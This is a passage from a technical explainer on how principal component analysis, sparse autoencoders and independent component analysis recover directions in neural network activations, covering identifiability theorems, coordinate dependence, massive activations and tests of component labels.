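For example, f = (3, 1) and g = (2, 1) give a logit of 7. If we double f's second coordinate and halve g's, they become (3, 2) and (2, 0.5), and the logit is still 7. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, subtracting one constant vector from all the unembeddings also leaves the probabilities unchanged, since it shifts every logit for a given text by the same amount. Two models can therefore assign the same probability to every token after every text and still have different principal components.

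Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a converse. If two models with d-dimensional embeddings f and f′ produce the same probabilities, then under one further condition f′ must be an invertible linear map of f. The proof is short:

1. The ratio of the probabilities of tokens a and b is the same in both models. Taking logarithms removes the softmax denominator and gives (g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀf′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x).
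2. Choose d pairs of tokens and put their unembedding differences in the columns of matrices L′ and L. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x) for every text x.
3. If L′ and L are invertible, f′(x) = (LL′⁻¹)ᵀf(x).

Roeder and colleagues also require what they call diversity, which means that token pairs exist for which both matrices are invertible. This takes at least d + 1 tokens, and language models usually have far more tokens than dimensions.

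Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, dropped the diversity condition and allowed the two models to have different dimensions. Let F be the span of the embeddings and let G be the span of the unembedding differences g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀), where y₀ is any fixed token. Let P project onto the part of F that G reaches when projected onto F, and let Q project onto the part of G that F reaches when projected onto G. Only these parts affect the logit differences. With tildes for the second model, the probabilities agree exactly when the two models' parts have equal dimension and

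Pf(x) = M P̃f̃(x) and Qg₀(y) = N Q̃g̃₀(y),

where M and N are invertible between the corresponding parts and satisfy MᵀN = P̃Q̃, so that the dot products agree. When diversity holds and the dimensions match, this reduces to f = Mf̃ and g₀ = M⁻ᵀg̃₀.

Without diversity, the remaining part of the embedding can differ between models in any way, including nonlinearly. Suppose every unembedding has the same third coordinate. The third coordinate of the embedding then adds the same amount to every logit and has no effect on the probabilities. It could be zero in one model and 100 times the number of words in the text in another, and the first principal component of the second model would reflect little more than text length. Marconato and colleagues point out that large distortions of this kind would dominate the covariance matrix. They infer that the distortions are small in practice, because published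 PCA plots of real models often show the parallel structure that large distortions would hide. Something other than the output distribution, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm, must then be limiting them.

Both theorems concern models with exactly equal output distributions. Marconato and colleagues list reasons why separately trained models may not meet this condition: the embedding dimension limits what a model can express, and a softmax cannot assign zero probability to token sequences that never occur in real text.

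### How closely trained models agree

Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction on four pretrained versions of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each and measured how well linear maps could align the activations of each pair of models. The last layers aligned better than three earlier layers, as the theorem would suggest. In small image models, alignment improved with more training data and greater width.

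The GPT-2 test is only loosely connected to the theorem, because the theorem assumes models of equal width and the four models have different widths. The alignment method also first reduced each model's activations to their leading principal components, which depend on the coordinates.

More recent evidence suggests that models trained from different seeds may differ by less than a general linear map. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares independently trained transformers of the same architecture, with up to 70 million parameters (Pythia-70m). A sparse autoencoder trained on one model's residual stream reconstructed another's worse than a constant guess would. With a single fitted rotation between the models, it explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance in the Pythia models. If two models differ only by a rotation, PCA gives the same eigenvalues and the same readings in both. However,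 the comparison tested only rotations, the models were small, and the rotation only partly recovered the activity patterns of individual atoms.

Theory also predicts that some classifiers learn representations that are determined up to little more than a rotation. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each input comes from a hidden vector on a sphere, and that the vectors of each class cluster around a centre according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a round Gaussian. It analyses a network trained to give every training example its own label. If the classifier's weight vectors must have unit length, the learned representation matches the hidden vectors up to a rotation and one overall scale. If the weights can have any length, the match is only up to a general linear map,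 as in the paper's theorem for ordinary classification.

The unit-length rule helps by restricting the cancelling transformation M⁻ᵀ, which must keep every weight vector at length 1. When there are enough vectors in enough directions, only a rotation does that. Language models generally don't constrain their unembeddings this way. The match also weakened as dimension increased in Reizinger and colleagues' simulations of ordinary classification. A linear map from the learned representation explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in five hidden dimensions but 82 per cent in twenty.

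### Stating which changes are permitted

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that a claim about linear representation is incomplete until it names the transformations that count as mere changes of description. A claim that holds under a wider set of transformations is stronger. Their audit of common quantities includes these:

| Permitted changes of coordinates | Quantities that keep their value or move with the coordinates |
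|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Rank and span of the centred activations, whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotation, uniform scaling and a shift | The above, plus angles, ratios of eigenvalues and the leading principal subspace |
| Rotation and a shift | The above, plus lengths, distances and reconstruction error |

The architecture, as well as the analyst, determines which changes of coordinates are permitted. If the architecture allows a change that leaves the network's function intact, any quantity that varies under that change is not a property of the function. These changes differ between parts of the network. In an attention head, the network multiplies the residual stream by matrices W_Q and W_K to obtain queries q and keys k. In the basic design, only their dot product qᵀk affects how much attention one token pays to another. Replacing W_Q by ΛW_Q and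 W_K by Λ⁻ᵀW_K, for any invertible Λ, preserves this product and leaves the residual stream unchanged, but it can change the principal components of the keys. Many current models encode position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates, which leaves only a separate rotation and scaling of each pair, but these can still change the components.

Yao and colleagues also distinguish two uses of a direction that analysts often merge: pushing activations and reading them. Under h → Mh, a vector v used to push the activations becomes Mv, but a vector w used to read them must become M⁻ᵀw to give the same reading. PCA uses each component for both. In the doubled coordinates of the two-source example, the first component is about (0.48, 0.87). In the original coordinates, its reading direction is (0.48, 1.75) and its pushing direction is (0.48, 0.44), which are 32 degrees apart. Treating a reading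 direction as a pushing direction therefore requires choosing an inner product, even when both are lists of the same length.

### An inner product taken from the model

One response is to derive the inner product from the model. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a causal inner product, which makes two concepts perpendicular if either can change without changing the other. Male–female and English–French are such a pair, because either language can be combined with either sex. In the usual construction, described in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), the causal inner product of two unembedding directions a and b is aᵀΣ⁻¹b, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. This equals the ordinary dot product of a and b after whitening by Σ^(−1/2).

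This inner product is unaffected by the cancelling transformation. If the unembeddings change by M⁻ᵀ, then Σ⁻¹ becomes MΣ⁻¹Mᵀ, and

(M⁻ᵀa)ᵀ(MΣ⁻¹Mᵀ)(M⁻ᵀb) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b.

The matching squared length for a change δ in an embedding is δᵀΣδ. This is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the changes that δ makes to the logits, so PCA with this length would rank directions in the final layer by their effect on the output. Σ weights all tokens equally, whether rare or common. Weighting them by frequency would give a different inner product that is also independent of the coordinates.

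Park and colleagues reported that experiments on LLaMA-2 supported the predicted perpendicularity. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that the same perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Whitening can produce it, and so can high dimension alone. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude, so they are within about a degree of perpendicular. Perpendicular concepts are therefore weak evidence that the chosen inner product is the right one. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the original method also covers only two-valued concepts that a pair of single tokens can distinguish. Truthfulness, for example, has no such pair.

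### The coordinates a trained network has

One reply is that training produces one particular network with actual coordinates, even if other networks could compute the same function. Yao and colleagues agree that lengths and angles in that network are facts about it, but say that an analyst who wants to generalize must show that they recur across seeds and training runs.

The operations inside a network can also favour some coordinates. The ReLU function sets each negative entry of a hidden layer to zero. Rotating the neurons before this step is not equivalent to rotating them after it, so ReLU distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. The scale of each neuron, however, is arbitrary. Because ReLU(2a) = 2ReLU(a), doubling one neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but it can change the layer's principal components.

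Normalization limits which changes of coordinates the weights can absorb. Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides an activation vector by a multiple of its length before each layer reads it. A rotation preserves length, so the weights can absorb a rotation of the residual stream once the learned gain on each coordinate is merged into the next weight matrix. But doubling one coordinate changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, and no fixed matrix can undo that. The ordinary dot product is therefore a less arbitrary choice in the residual stream than among queries and keys. The architecture also permits less freedom than the theorems of Roeder and Marconato, which let the embedding be any function of the text.

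The optimizer can favour certain axes even when no operation in the network does. Adam, a standard optimizer for transformers, divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size. On the first step, this keeps almost only the signs, so a gradient of (3, 1) produces a step along (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient produces a step along (1, 0) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent would move along (3, 1) in both cases.

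Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function but had rotated query and key coordinates. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as much as copies that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the relative difference between their products W_QᵀW_K was 56 per cent. Under Muon, an optimizer whose updates rotate with the coordinates, the copies separated only later and by no more than the perturbed copies did.

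*From Attention to Activation* (2024) traces extreme values in particular coordinates of the residual stream to optimizers such as Adam, and shows that computing Adam's running estimates in a rotated basis nearly eliminates them. These coordinates have large variances, so they can strongly influence PCA. Adam's sensitivity to the choice of axes depends on the architecture. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotating the parameters barely affected Adam's training of the image network ResNet-50 but made Adam less effective at training transformers.

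None of this shows that a favoured axis has a meaning. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ordinary dot product partly captures semantic structure in LLaMA-2, even though the training objective does not determine it, which is some reason not to dismiss a network's own geometry.

### The mix of texts

Even with the network and its coordinates fixed, the components depend on which texts the analyst runs through it. Suppose each source in the two-source example is inactive in 90 per cent of texts and has strength 10/3 in the rest. A source that is active with strength a in a fraction p of texts has variance p(1 − p)a², which here is 0.1 × 0.9 × (10/3)² = 1, as before. Now let the analyst choose texts in which the second source is active half the time, still independently of the first. Its variance rises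 to 2.78, and the covariance matrix becomes

C = d₁d₁ᵀ + 2.78 d₂d₂ᵀ,

with rows (2, 1.33) and (1.33, 1.78). The first component turns by 16 degrees. It was 27 degrees from each source direction and is now about 11 degrees from the second and 43 from the first.

A property contributes as little variance when nearly every text has it as when nearly every text lacks it, so making a source more frequent does not always increase its variance. If the second source were active in 90 per cent of texts, its variance would return to 1 and the components to their original directions.

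Combining two collections of texts can also create a component that neither has alone. Let a fraction p of the texts come from a collection with covariance C₁ and the rest from one with covariance C₂, and let δ be the difference between their mean activation vectors. The covariance of the mixture is

C = pC₁ + (1 − p)C₂ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ.

Suppose prose and computer code each have variance 1 in every direction, and their means are 4 apart. In an equal mixture, the direction that separates them has variance 1 + 0.25 × 16 = 5, compared with 1 in every other direction, so it is the first component. With 1 per cent code, its variance is only 1.16. In either collection alone, every direction has the same variance, so there is no first component. The first component of the equal mixture does distinguish code from prose, but its rank depends on how the analyst assembled the data.

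### Centring, standardizing and whitening

Subtracting the mean is part of PCA, but some analysts skip this step and so decompose C + μμᵀ instead of C, where μ is the mean activation vector. If the activations in the original two-source example had mean (0, 3), the first uncentred component would lie about 3 degrees from the direction of that mean and would mostly measure what all texts have in common. Centring each collection separately also changes the result, because it removes the δδᵀ term and with it the component that separates prose from code.

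Standardizing means dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. This cancels any rescaling of individual coordinates, so doubling the second one no longer affects the components. However, the result now depends on the choice of axes. In two dimensions, the standardized covariance matrix always has rows (1, r) and (r, 1), where r is the correlation between the coordinates. Unless r is zero, the components lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), whatever the sources are. Rotating the activations before standardizing generally changes the readings, whereas ordinary PCA gives the same readings after a rotation.

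The effects on the first component of the two-source example are as follows:

| Treatment | Weight on z₁ | Weight on z₂ | Share of its variance from the second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.89 | 0.89 | 50% |
| Second coordinate doubled | 0.48 | 1.69 | 92% |
| Coordinates standardized | 0.61 | 1.07 | 76% |
| Second source active in half the texts | 0.74 | 0.98 | 83% |

Whitening, which replaces each centred activation vector h with C^(−1/2)h, removes more of the dependence on coordinates. If two sets of activations differ by any invertible linear map, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation. But whitening also gives every direction variance 1, so PCA can no longer distinguish between directions.

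## What principal components of network activations turn out to represent

PCA does not guarantee that its components match anything meaningful, though in a particular network they may. In one image classifier, the leading components were easier to interpret than neurons, but in many language models the first component mostly reflects a few tokens with extreme activations.

### Components and neurons in AlexNet

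The most favourable evidence comes from Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), who compared principal components with individual neurons in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*. They studied AlexNet, an early deep network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet dataset. In its first fully connected layer, the first 42 components account for 80 per cent of the activation variance, as much as the 2,782 highest-variance neurons do.

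Dey and colleagues then tested whether the network depends on these directions. They removed components from a layer's activations cumulatively, starting with the highest variance, and measured how much classification accuracy fell. They did the same with neurons. In most layers, removing the leading components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of high-variance neurons.

A user study with 22 participants compared the interpretability of principal components and individual neurons. For each component or neuron, participants saw two rows of images, one showing points along the direction in order and the other showing the same points shuffled. They had to pick the row with a coherent transition from left to right, so guessing would succeed half the time. On average they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the advantage was largest in the second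 convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

These are good reasons to prefer components to neurons when inspecting AlexNet, but they are weak evidence that the components are its sources. PCA was certain to do better on variance because it maximizes captured variance, though the size of the difference shows how strongly the neurons' activations are correlated. Rotating the 42 components within their subspace would not change the total variance they capture.

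Similarly, the accuracy left after removing k components depends only on the subspace they span. The test also removed equal numbers of components and neurons, and the components carried more variance, so removing them changed the activations more. If both removals had taken away equal variance, the difference in accuracy would be better evidence of which directions the network uses.

The user study examined individual directions but compared them only with neurons. Rotated axes within the leading subspace would also have high variance and might produce equally coherent rows of images. Testing such axes would show whether people find the components themselves interpretable or just any direction in that subspace.

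In an earlier workshop paper, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built a layer of 28 Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges. The filters differed in frequency (how closely spaced the stripes are), angle and phase (where the light and dark stripes fall), so the researchers knew which properties an analysis should find. They applied PCA to the filters' activations, generated images for points along each component, and looked for the property that changed. With either three or six components, PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle, whereas ICA found all three. They suggested that PCA missed angle because its components must be perpendicular.

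They also looked for seven properties in each of the first two layers of InceptionV1, another image classifier, using earlier manual studies as a guide. With 16 components, PCA found five of the seven in the first layer and six in the second, missing the contrast between green and red in both. The researchers judged the images themselves and knew which properties they hoped to see, and they acknowledge that this risks confirmation bias. Angle and phase are also imperfect tests of source recovery. A filter's response isn't proportional to either, so neither has to correspond to a single direction.

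### Vector length and extreme tokens

In a language model, the first principal component may measure little more than the length of the activation vector. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, ran Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or open to dispute, and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each prompt. At layer 12, the first component explained 92.2 per cent of the variance, and its correlation with vector length was 0.99995. After Lee scaled every vector to length 1 and ran PCA again, the first component explained 26.1 per cent.

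The first principal component can mostly reflect the length of activation vectors when they share a strong common direction. Suppose each vector is rm + e, where m is a fixed unit vector, r is a large positive number that varies between prompts, and e is a small remainder that carries the content. The vector's length is then close to r. If r varies much more than e, the first component lies close to m, and the projection onto it also tracks r. Dividing each vector by its length removes most of the variation due to r.

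The small remainder of the variance can still contain the information an analyst wants. In Lee's plots of the first two components, the four kinds of statement did not form separate clusters, but a linear classifier trained on the full vectors could distinguish coherent statements from the others. Its balanced accuracy on families of statements not used in training was 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18 (chance is 0.5).

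A few extreme tokens can have the same effect on PCA as widespread variation in length. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the first component accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. Early layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, tokens that receive attention from other tokens largely regardless of their own meaning.

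A small fraction of tokens can dominate the first component because the gap between the means of two groups adds variance along the direction that separates them, as in the mixture of prose and code. Suppose every text has 128 tokens, ordinary variation has a total variance of 1, and the mean of the first tokens lies 100 units from the mean of the others. The gap adds a variance of (1/128) × (127/128) × 100² ≈ 77.5, so the first component holds nearly 99 per cent of the total variance, although it separates less than 1 per cent of the tokens from the rest.

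Dropping the first token sometimes solves the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share remained at 99.7 per cent, which suggests that extreme tokens also occur later in the texts. An analyst therefore needs to check vector lengths at every position. The effect also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component accounted for 93 to 94 per cent of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11 per cent at the final layer.

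A single principal component can also dominate the variance in image transformers. In DINOv2, the first component held 96.2 per cent of the variance across image patches. Adding register tokens, extra tokens in which the network can store intermediate results, reduced this to about 4 per cent.

In the affected language models, the large eigengap makes the first component unusually stable across samples that include the extreme tokens. The component reflects something the model uses, but it has little to do with the subject of a text and can disappear when the analyst drops a single token position.

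### Better reconstruction without unique directions

A dominant first component also distorts comparisons between methods. Let w be its share of the variance. The fraction of variance that a reconstruction leaves unexplained is

w × (fraction unexplained along the first component) + (1 − w) × (fraction unexplained elsewhere).

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the first principal component's share of the variance, w, is 0.99888. Delisle and Tan's SAEs reproduced this component almost perfectly but left 33 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained. That is only 0.00112 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0004 of the total, so the SAEs appear to explain 99.96 per cent of the variance.

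Delisle and Tan therefore compared PCA and SAEs on the variance outside the first component, with 64 coefficients per token for each method. Fixed PCA used the next 64 components for every token. Adaptive PCA chose, for each token, the 64 components with the largest squared readings. The SAE chose up to 64 atoms from a dictionary with four times as many atoms as the layer has dimensions. The fractions of variance left unexplained were as follows:

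| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

Part of the SAE's advantage comes from choosing different directions for each token, since adaptive PCA also did better than fixed PCA. The rest comes from its larger, learned dictionary. The comparison slightly favoured PCA, because the SAE had to use some of its 64 coefficients to represent the first component. The result suggests that these activation vectors are better described as sparse combinations of many directions than as points near a 64-dimensional subspace.

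Better reconstruction does not make the atoms unique. Delisle and Tan ranked the atoms in each SAE by how much zeroing an atom's coefficient worsened the model's predictions. They then searched SAEs trained from other random seeds for matches, meaning atoms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 atoms had no match. Among 50 atoms picked at random, 19 to 27 would have had no match.

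The first component causes much of this instability, because an SAE can build it in many ways. Suppose it points along (1, 0). A single atom in that direction can reproduce it, but so can the atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with coefficient 0.83, because their second coordinates cancel. Many other pairs also work, and if the SAE limits only the number of active atoms, the training objective doesn't favour one pair over another. Two runs can therefore learn different atoms and reconstruct the activations equally well.

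Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 atoms with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Agreement across the whole dictionary remained at 44–68 per cent, so massive activations explain the instability of only the top-ranked atoms.

### Recalling facts

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether directions correspond to knowledge stored in the model, which reconstruction doesn't test. It compares SAEs, PCA, ICA and random directions on factual recall in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using incomplete statements such as "The capital of Flanders is", where the correct answer is Brussels. For each prompt, the researchers removed the directions with readings above 30 per cent of the largest and measured the relative fall in the probability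 of the correct answer.

They also measured interpretability with a second language model, GPT-4o mini. They gave it the three facts with the highest readings along a direction. It generated an explanation and used that to predict the readings for six other facts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual readings.

In Gemma 2 9B, removing the selected SAE atoms reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 78 per cent, and the atoms had an interpretability score of about 0.64. ICA came second on both measures. Chen and colleagues reported the SAE's advantage over each method as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

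| Measure, Gemma 2 9B | SAE over ICA | SAE over PCA | SAE over random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in answer probability | 0.63 | 0.99 | 3.81 |
| Interpretability score | 0.85 | 1.27 | 2.09 |

The order was the same in the 2B model. A value above 0.8 conventionally counts as large, so PCA did clearly worse than the SAE on both measures. PCA still appears to have been much better than random directions at finding parts of the activation that matter for recall.

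One weakness of the comparison is that the number of directions removed may have differed greatly between methods. PCA kept enough components to explain 95 per cent of the variance, while the SAE had four times as many atoms as the layer has dimensions. Chen and colleagues give the same fourfold figure for ICA and for the perpendicular random directions, but as they describe them, neither method can return more directions than the layer has dimensions.

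The ablation measure is also hard to interpret. The researchers compared the model's original answer probability with its probability after they replaced the activation with its reconstruction and removed the selected directions. Reconstruction error alone could lower the probability, so a method that reconstructs poorly could appear to have found more important directions. Comparing the answer probabilities for the reconstruction with and without the selected directions would separate the two effects.

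### Waves without an oscillating source

When activation vectors form a sequence, for example across tokens, layers or training steps, their principal components can show patterns that result from the ordering alone. Analysts often plot the projections onto each component against position in the sequence. Smooth data tend to produce waves in these plots, called phantom oscillations, even if nothing oscillates.

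Put the centred activation vectors in the rows of a matrix X, one for each time. A principal component v satisfies XᵀXv = λv, apart from a constant factor in λ. Multiplying both sides by X gives

XXᵀ(Xv) = λ(Xv).

The readings Xv are therefore an eigenvector of XXᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between activation vectors at different times. Suppose these dot products depend only on how far apart the times are, as they do for many smooth series away from the ends. Multiplying XXᵀ by a cosine wave then adds up shifted copies of the wave, in pairs with equal weights. For each pair,

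cos(ω(t + s)) + cos(ω(t − s)) = 2cos(ωs)cos(ωt),

which is the same wave with a different height. Waves are therefore approximate eigenvectors. If activations at neighbouring times are similar, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues and appear as the first components.

A random walk gives a similar result. Suppose each activation vector equals the previous one plus an independent random step, and the walk is long and has many dimensions. Taking differences between neighbouring times recovers the independent steps. As a result, the inverse of XXᵀ, leaving aside the constant series that centring removes, is approximately proportional to a matrix that takes second differences and reverses their sign. The second difference of a cosine wave is

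cos(ω(t + 1)) − 2cos(ωt) + cos(ω(t − 1)) = −2(1 − cos ω)cos(ωt),

so cosine waves are again the eigenvectors. For a walk of T steps, the readings along the kth component follow cos(πkt/T). The eigenvalue is proportional to 1/(1 − cos ω), which for slow waves is close to 2/ω² and therefore proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the kth component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three explain about 61, 15 and 7 per cent.

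A plot of the first two components is also misleading. If the reading on the first component is cos θ, the reading on the second is cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, apart from scale, so the path is a parabola. An analyst might conclude that the network changes course halfway through, although every step was random. If the random steps favour no direction, another walk will produce the same cosine waves and parabola, but its components will point in unrelated directions in activation space.

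The principal components of a random walk can look like waves even when nothing oscillates. This could matter when researchers follow the residual stream from layer to layer, because it is a running sum of the layers' outputs. An artificial series with similar smoothness or step sizes but no oscillating source is a better control than shuffling the times. Shuffling destroys the smoothness of the series, so the waves disappear whether or not there was a real oscillation. Lengthening the recording also helps, because a real oscillation keeps its period, whereas the waves from a random walk stretch to fit the new length.

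### Contrasting prompts

PCA has a better chance of finding a named property if the analyst designs the data around it. Suppose an analyst writes pairs of prompts that are alike except that one asks for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one. Subtracting one activation vector from the other removes what the two prompts share. The difference for pair i is

δᵢ = aᵢd + eᵢ,

where d is the direction associated with the change from dishonest to honest, aᵢ is its strength in that pair, and eᵢ is everything else that changed. If aᵢd is usually much larger than eᵢ, the first component of the differences will lie close to d.

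Centring the differences can make PCA miss d. Suppose aᵢ is exactly 3 in every pair, while the remainder has mean zero and variance 4 along a direction perpendicular to d. Without centring, the mean square is 9 along d and 4 along the other direction, so PCA ranks d first. Centring removes the constant component along d, so PCA returns the other direction. The analyst can avoid this by not centring, or by reversing the order of subtraction in a random half of the pairs, which brings the average close to zero without changing the mean squares. In this example, averaging the differences in their original order of subtraction also gives d, including its sign, which PCA does not determine.

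The name "honesty" comes from how the analyst constructed the pairs, not from PCA. Its accuracy depends on whether anything else changed consistently within the pairs. If the dishonest prompts are longer or always contain a particular word, the direction d will include those differences. It will also combine any separate sources, such as honesty and politeness, that the prompts always change together.

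Lee's study has this kind of confound, although it used a classifier instead of PCA. Lee wrote all the coherent statements as controls for the contradictions, paradoxes and puzzles, so a direction that separates coherent statements from the others could partly reflect how the two groups were written. Classifiers that used only words, short character sequences or prompt length performed close to chance. Simple differences in wording are therefore an unlikely explanation, but subtler differences are still possible.

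### Designed sets of personas

Analysts can also apply PCA to personas. An analyst might write instructions for 200 personas, such as a judge, a pirate and a therapist, and have the model answer the same questions in the role of each one. Averaging the activations over each persona's answers gives one vector per persona. The principal components of these 200 vectors describe the main ways the personas differ, since using the same questions removes much of the variation in topic.

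The first principal component of activations collected for a list of characters might run from formal professionals to fantastical characters, but adding 50 villains to the list could make a different contrast the first component. The variation among the chosen characters need not match the main ways the model's behaviour varies in ordinary use.

The sample size is the number of personas, even if the averages come from millions of tokens. With 200 samples, the rule of Szwagier and Pennec treats neighbouring eigenvalues as equal if they differ by less than about 37 per cent of the larger one. If the eigenvalues were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the rule would separate the first component from the second, but not the second from the third. This is only a rough guide, because designed personas are not independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, but it suggests caution in naming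 a long list of persona components.

### Testing the label

An analyst can use held-out data to test whether a component's label applies beyond the examples it was based on. The analyst fixes the component and its label, predicts how new prompts or personas will score, and then measures their scores. The new examples need to differ in substance, not only in wording. Lee, for example, kept each statement, its paraphrases and its coherent control together when splitting the data for the classifier, which prevented the classifier from being tested on a rewording of a paradox it had trained on.

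Resampling tests whether a component is stable. The analyst repeatedly resamples the pairs or personas, reruns PCA, and measures the angle between the new component and the original. The analyst should resample whole pairs or personas, not individual tokens. If two components mix across resamples but the plane they span stays fixed, the analyst should interpret the plane rather than the individual components.

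An intervention tests whether changing the activations along the component changes the behaviour that its label predicts. Delisle and Tan's experiment on subject–verb agreement is a useful model, though it used SAE atoms. They set the coefficients of five atoms to their values in a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number. They counted an intervention as successful only if the model switched its preference between "is" and "are" and did not switch after a similar edit based on changing another noun. They chose the atoms using different sentence templates and words from those in the final test.

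The intervention never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B when the five atoms came from the 50 highest-ranked in a standard SAE. Excluding atoms aligned with the first principal component before choosing the five raised the success rates to 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 per cent respectively. Many of the original top-ranked atoms had caused large losses when removed, but editing them did not control agreement. A direction can therefore strongly affect a model's performance without having the specific effect its label suggests.

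To test a persona component, an analyst could add its direction to the network's activations and check whether the answers become more like those of the characters at one end of the component. Adding random directions of the same length, and other components, would show whether any disturbance has a similar effect. Even if none of these had a similar effect, some untested direction might, since different steering vectors can produce the same behaviour.

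## Independent component analysis: using non-Gaussianity to fix the rotation

A covariance matrix cannot distinguish a set of uncorrelated sources from a rotated version of the same set. Independent component analysis (ICA) makes the stronger assumption that the sources are statistically independent, so the value of one carries no information about the others. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presented ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to second order (variances and covariances). Independence also constrains higher-order averages. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent with mean zero and variance 1, the average of z₁²z₂² must be 1. Unless the sources are Gaussian, such constraints determine the rotation.

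### What whitening leaves unknown

As before, let h = Az, where the sources z have mean zero and variance 1, so that C = AAᵀ. If A is square and invertible, whitening the activations gives

x = C^(−1/2)h = Qz, where Q = C^(−1/2)A.

Multiplying Q by its own transpose gives

QQᵀ = C^(−1/2)AAᵀC^(−1/2) = C^(−1/2)CC^(−1/2) = I,

so Q is a rotation. Whitening has used all the information in the covariance matrix, and Q is the only thing still unknown.

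ICA also avoids PCA's dependence on coordinates. An invertible linear change of coordinates only rotates the whitened activations, and ICA has to find a rotation anyway, so the value of each component for a given input stays the same.

If the sources are independent Gaussians, their joint density is proportional to

exp(−(z₁² + z₂² + …)/2) = exp(−‖z‖²/2).

This depends only on the length of z, which rotations preserve. The whitened activations therefore have the same distribution whatever Q is, and no method can recover Q from them, even with unlimited data.

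### Comon's theorem

Comon proved that the directions in A are identifiable, up to order, sign and scale, under these conditions:

1. The sources are independent.
2. At most one of them is Gaussian.
3. The columns of A are linearly independent (A has full column rank), so there are no more sources than dimensions.

*Independent component analysis* (So, 2022) illustrates the third condition with a party where people hold separate conversations at d tables and at least d microphones each record a mixture of them. If there are more microphones than tables (more dimensions than sources), the noiseless data lie in a d-dimensional subspace. PCA can find that subspace, and within it the mixing matrix is square again.

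The proof relies on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian.

Suppose y = Rz is another set of independent sources, where R is a rotation. Each entry of y is a weighted sum of the true sources, with a row of R as its weights. If a source has a non-zero weight in two rows, it is Gaussian by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. At most one source is Gaussian, so the two rows share only that source, and their dot product has exactly one non-zero term. But the dot product must be zero, because the rows of a rotation are perpendicular. Each source therefore has a non-zero weight in only one row, so R can only reorder the sources and flip their signs.

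If several sources are Gaussian, the non-Gaussian ones are still identifiable. Only the Gaussian ones remain mixed, within the subspace they span.

*Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited* (Theis, 2004) gave a more direct proof based on the log-density. For independent sources, the log-density is a sum of single-variable functions, so its matrix of second derivatives H is diagonal at every point. Applying a rotation R to the sources turns H into RHRᵀ, which must also be diagonal if the rotated sources are independent. Wherever the diagonal entries of H all differ, this is possible only if R reorders axes or flips signs, for the same reason that distinct eigenvalues make principal components unique. For Gaussian sources with variance 1, H equals −I everywhere, so every rotation leaves it unchanged.

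### Kurtosis in the two-source example

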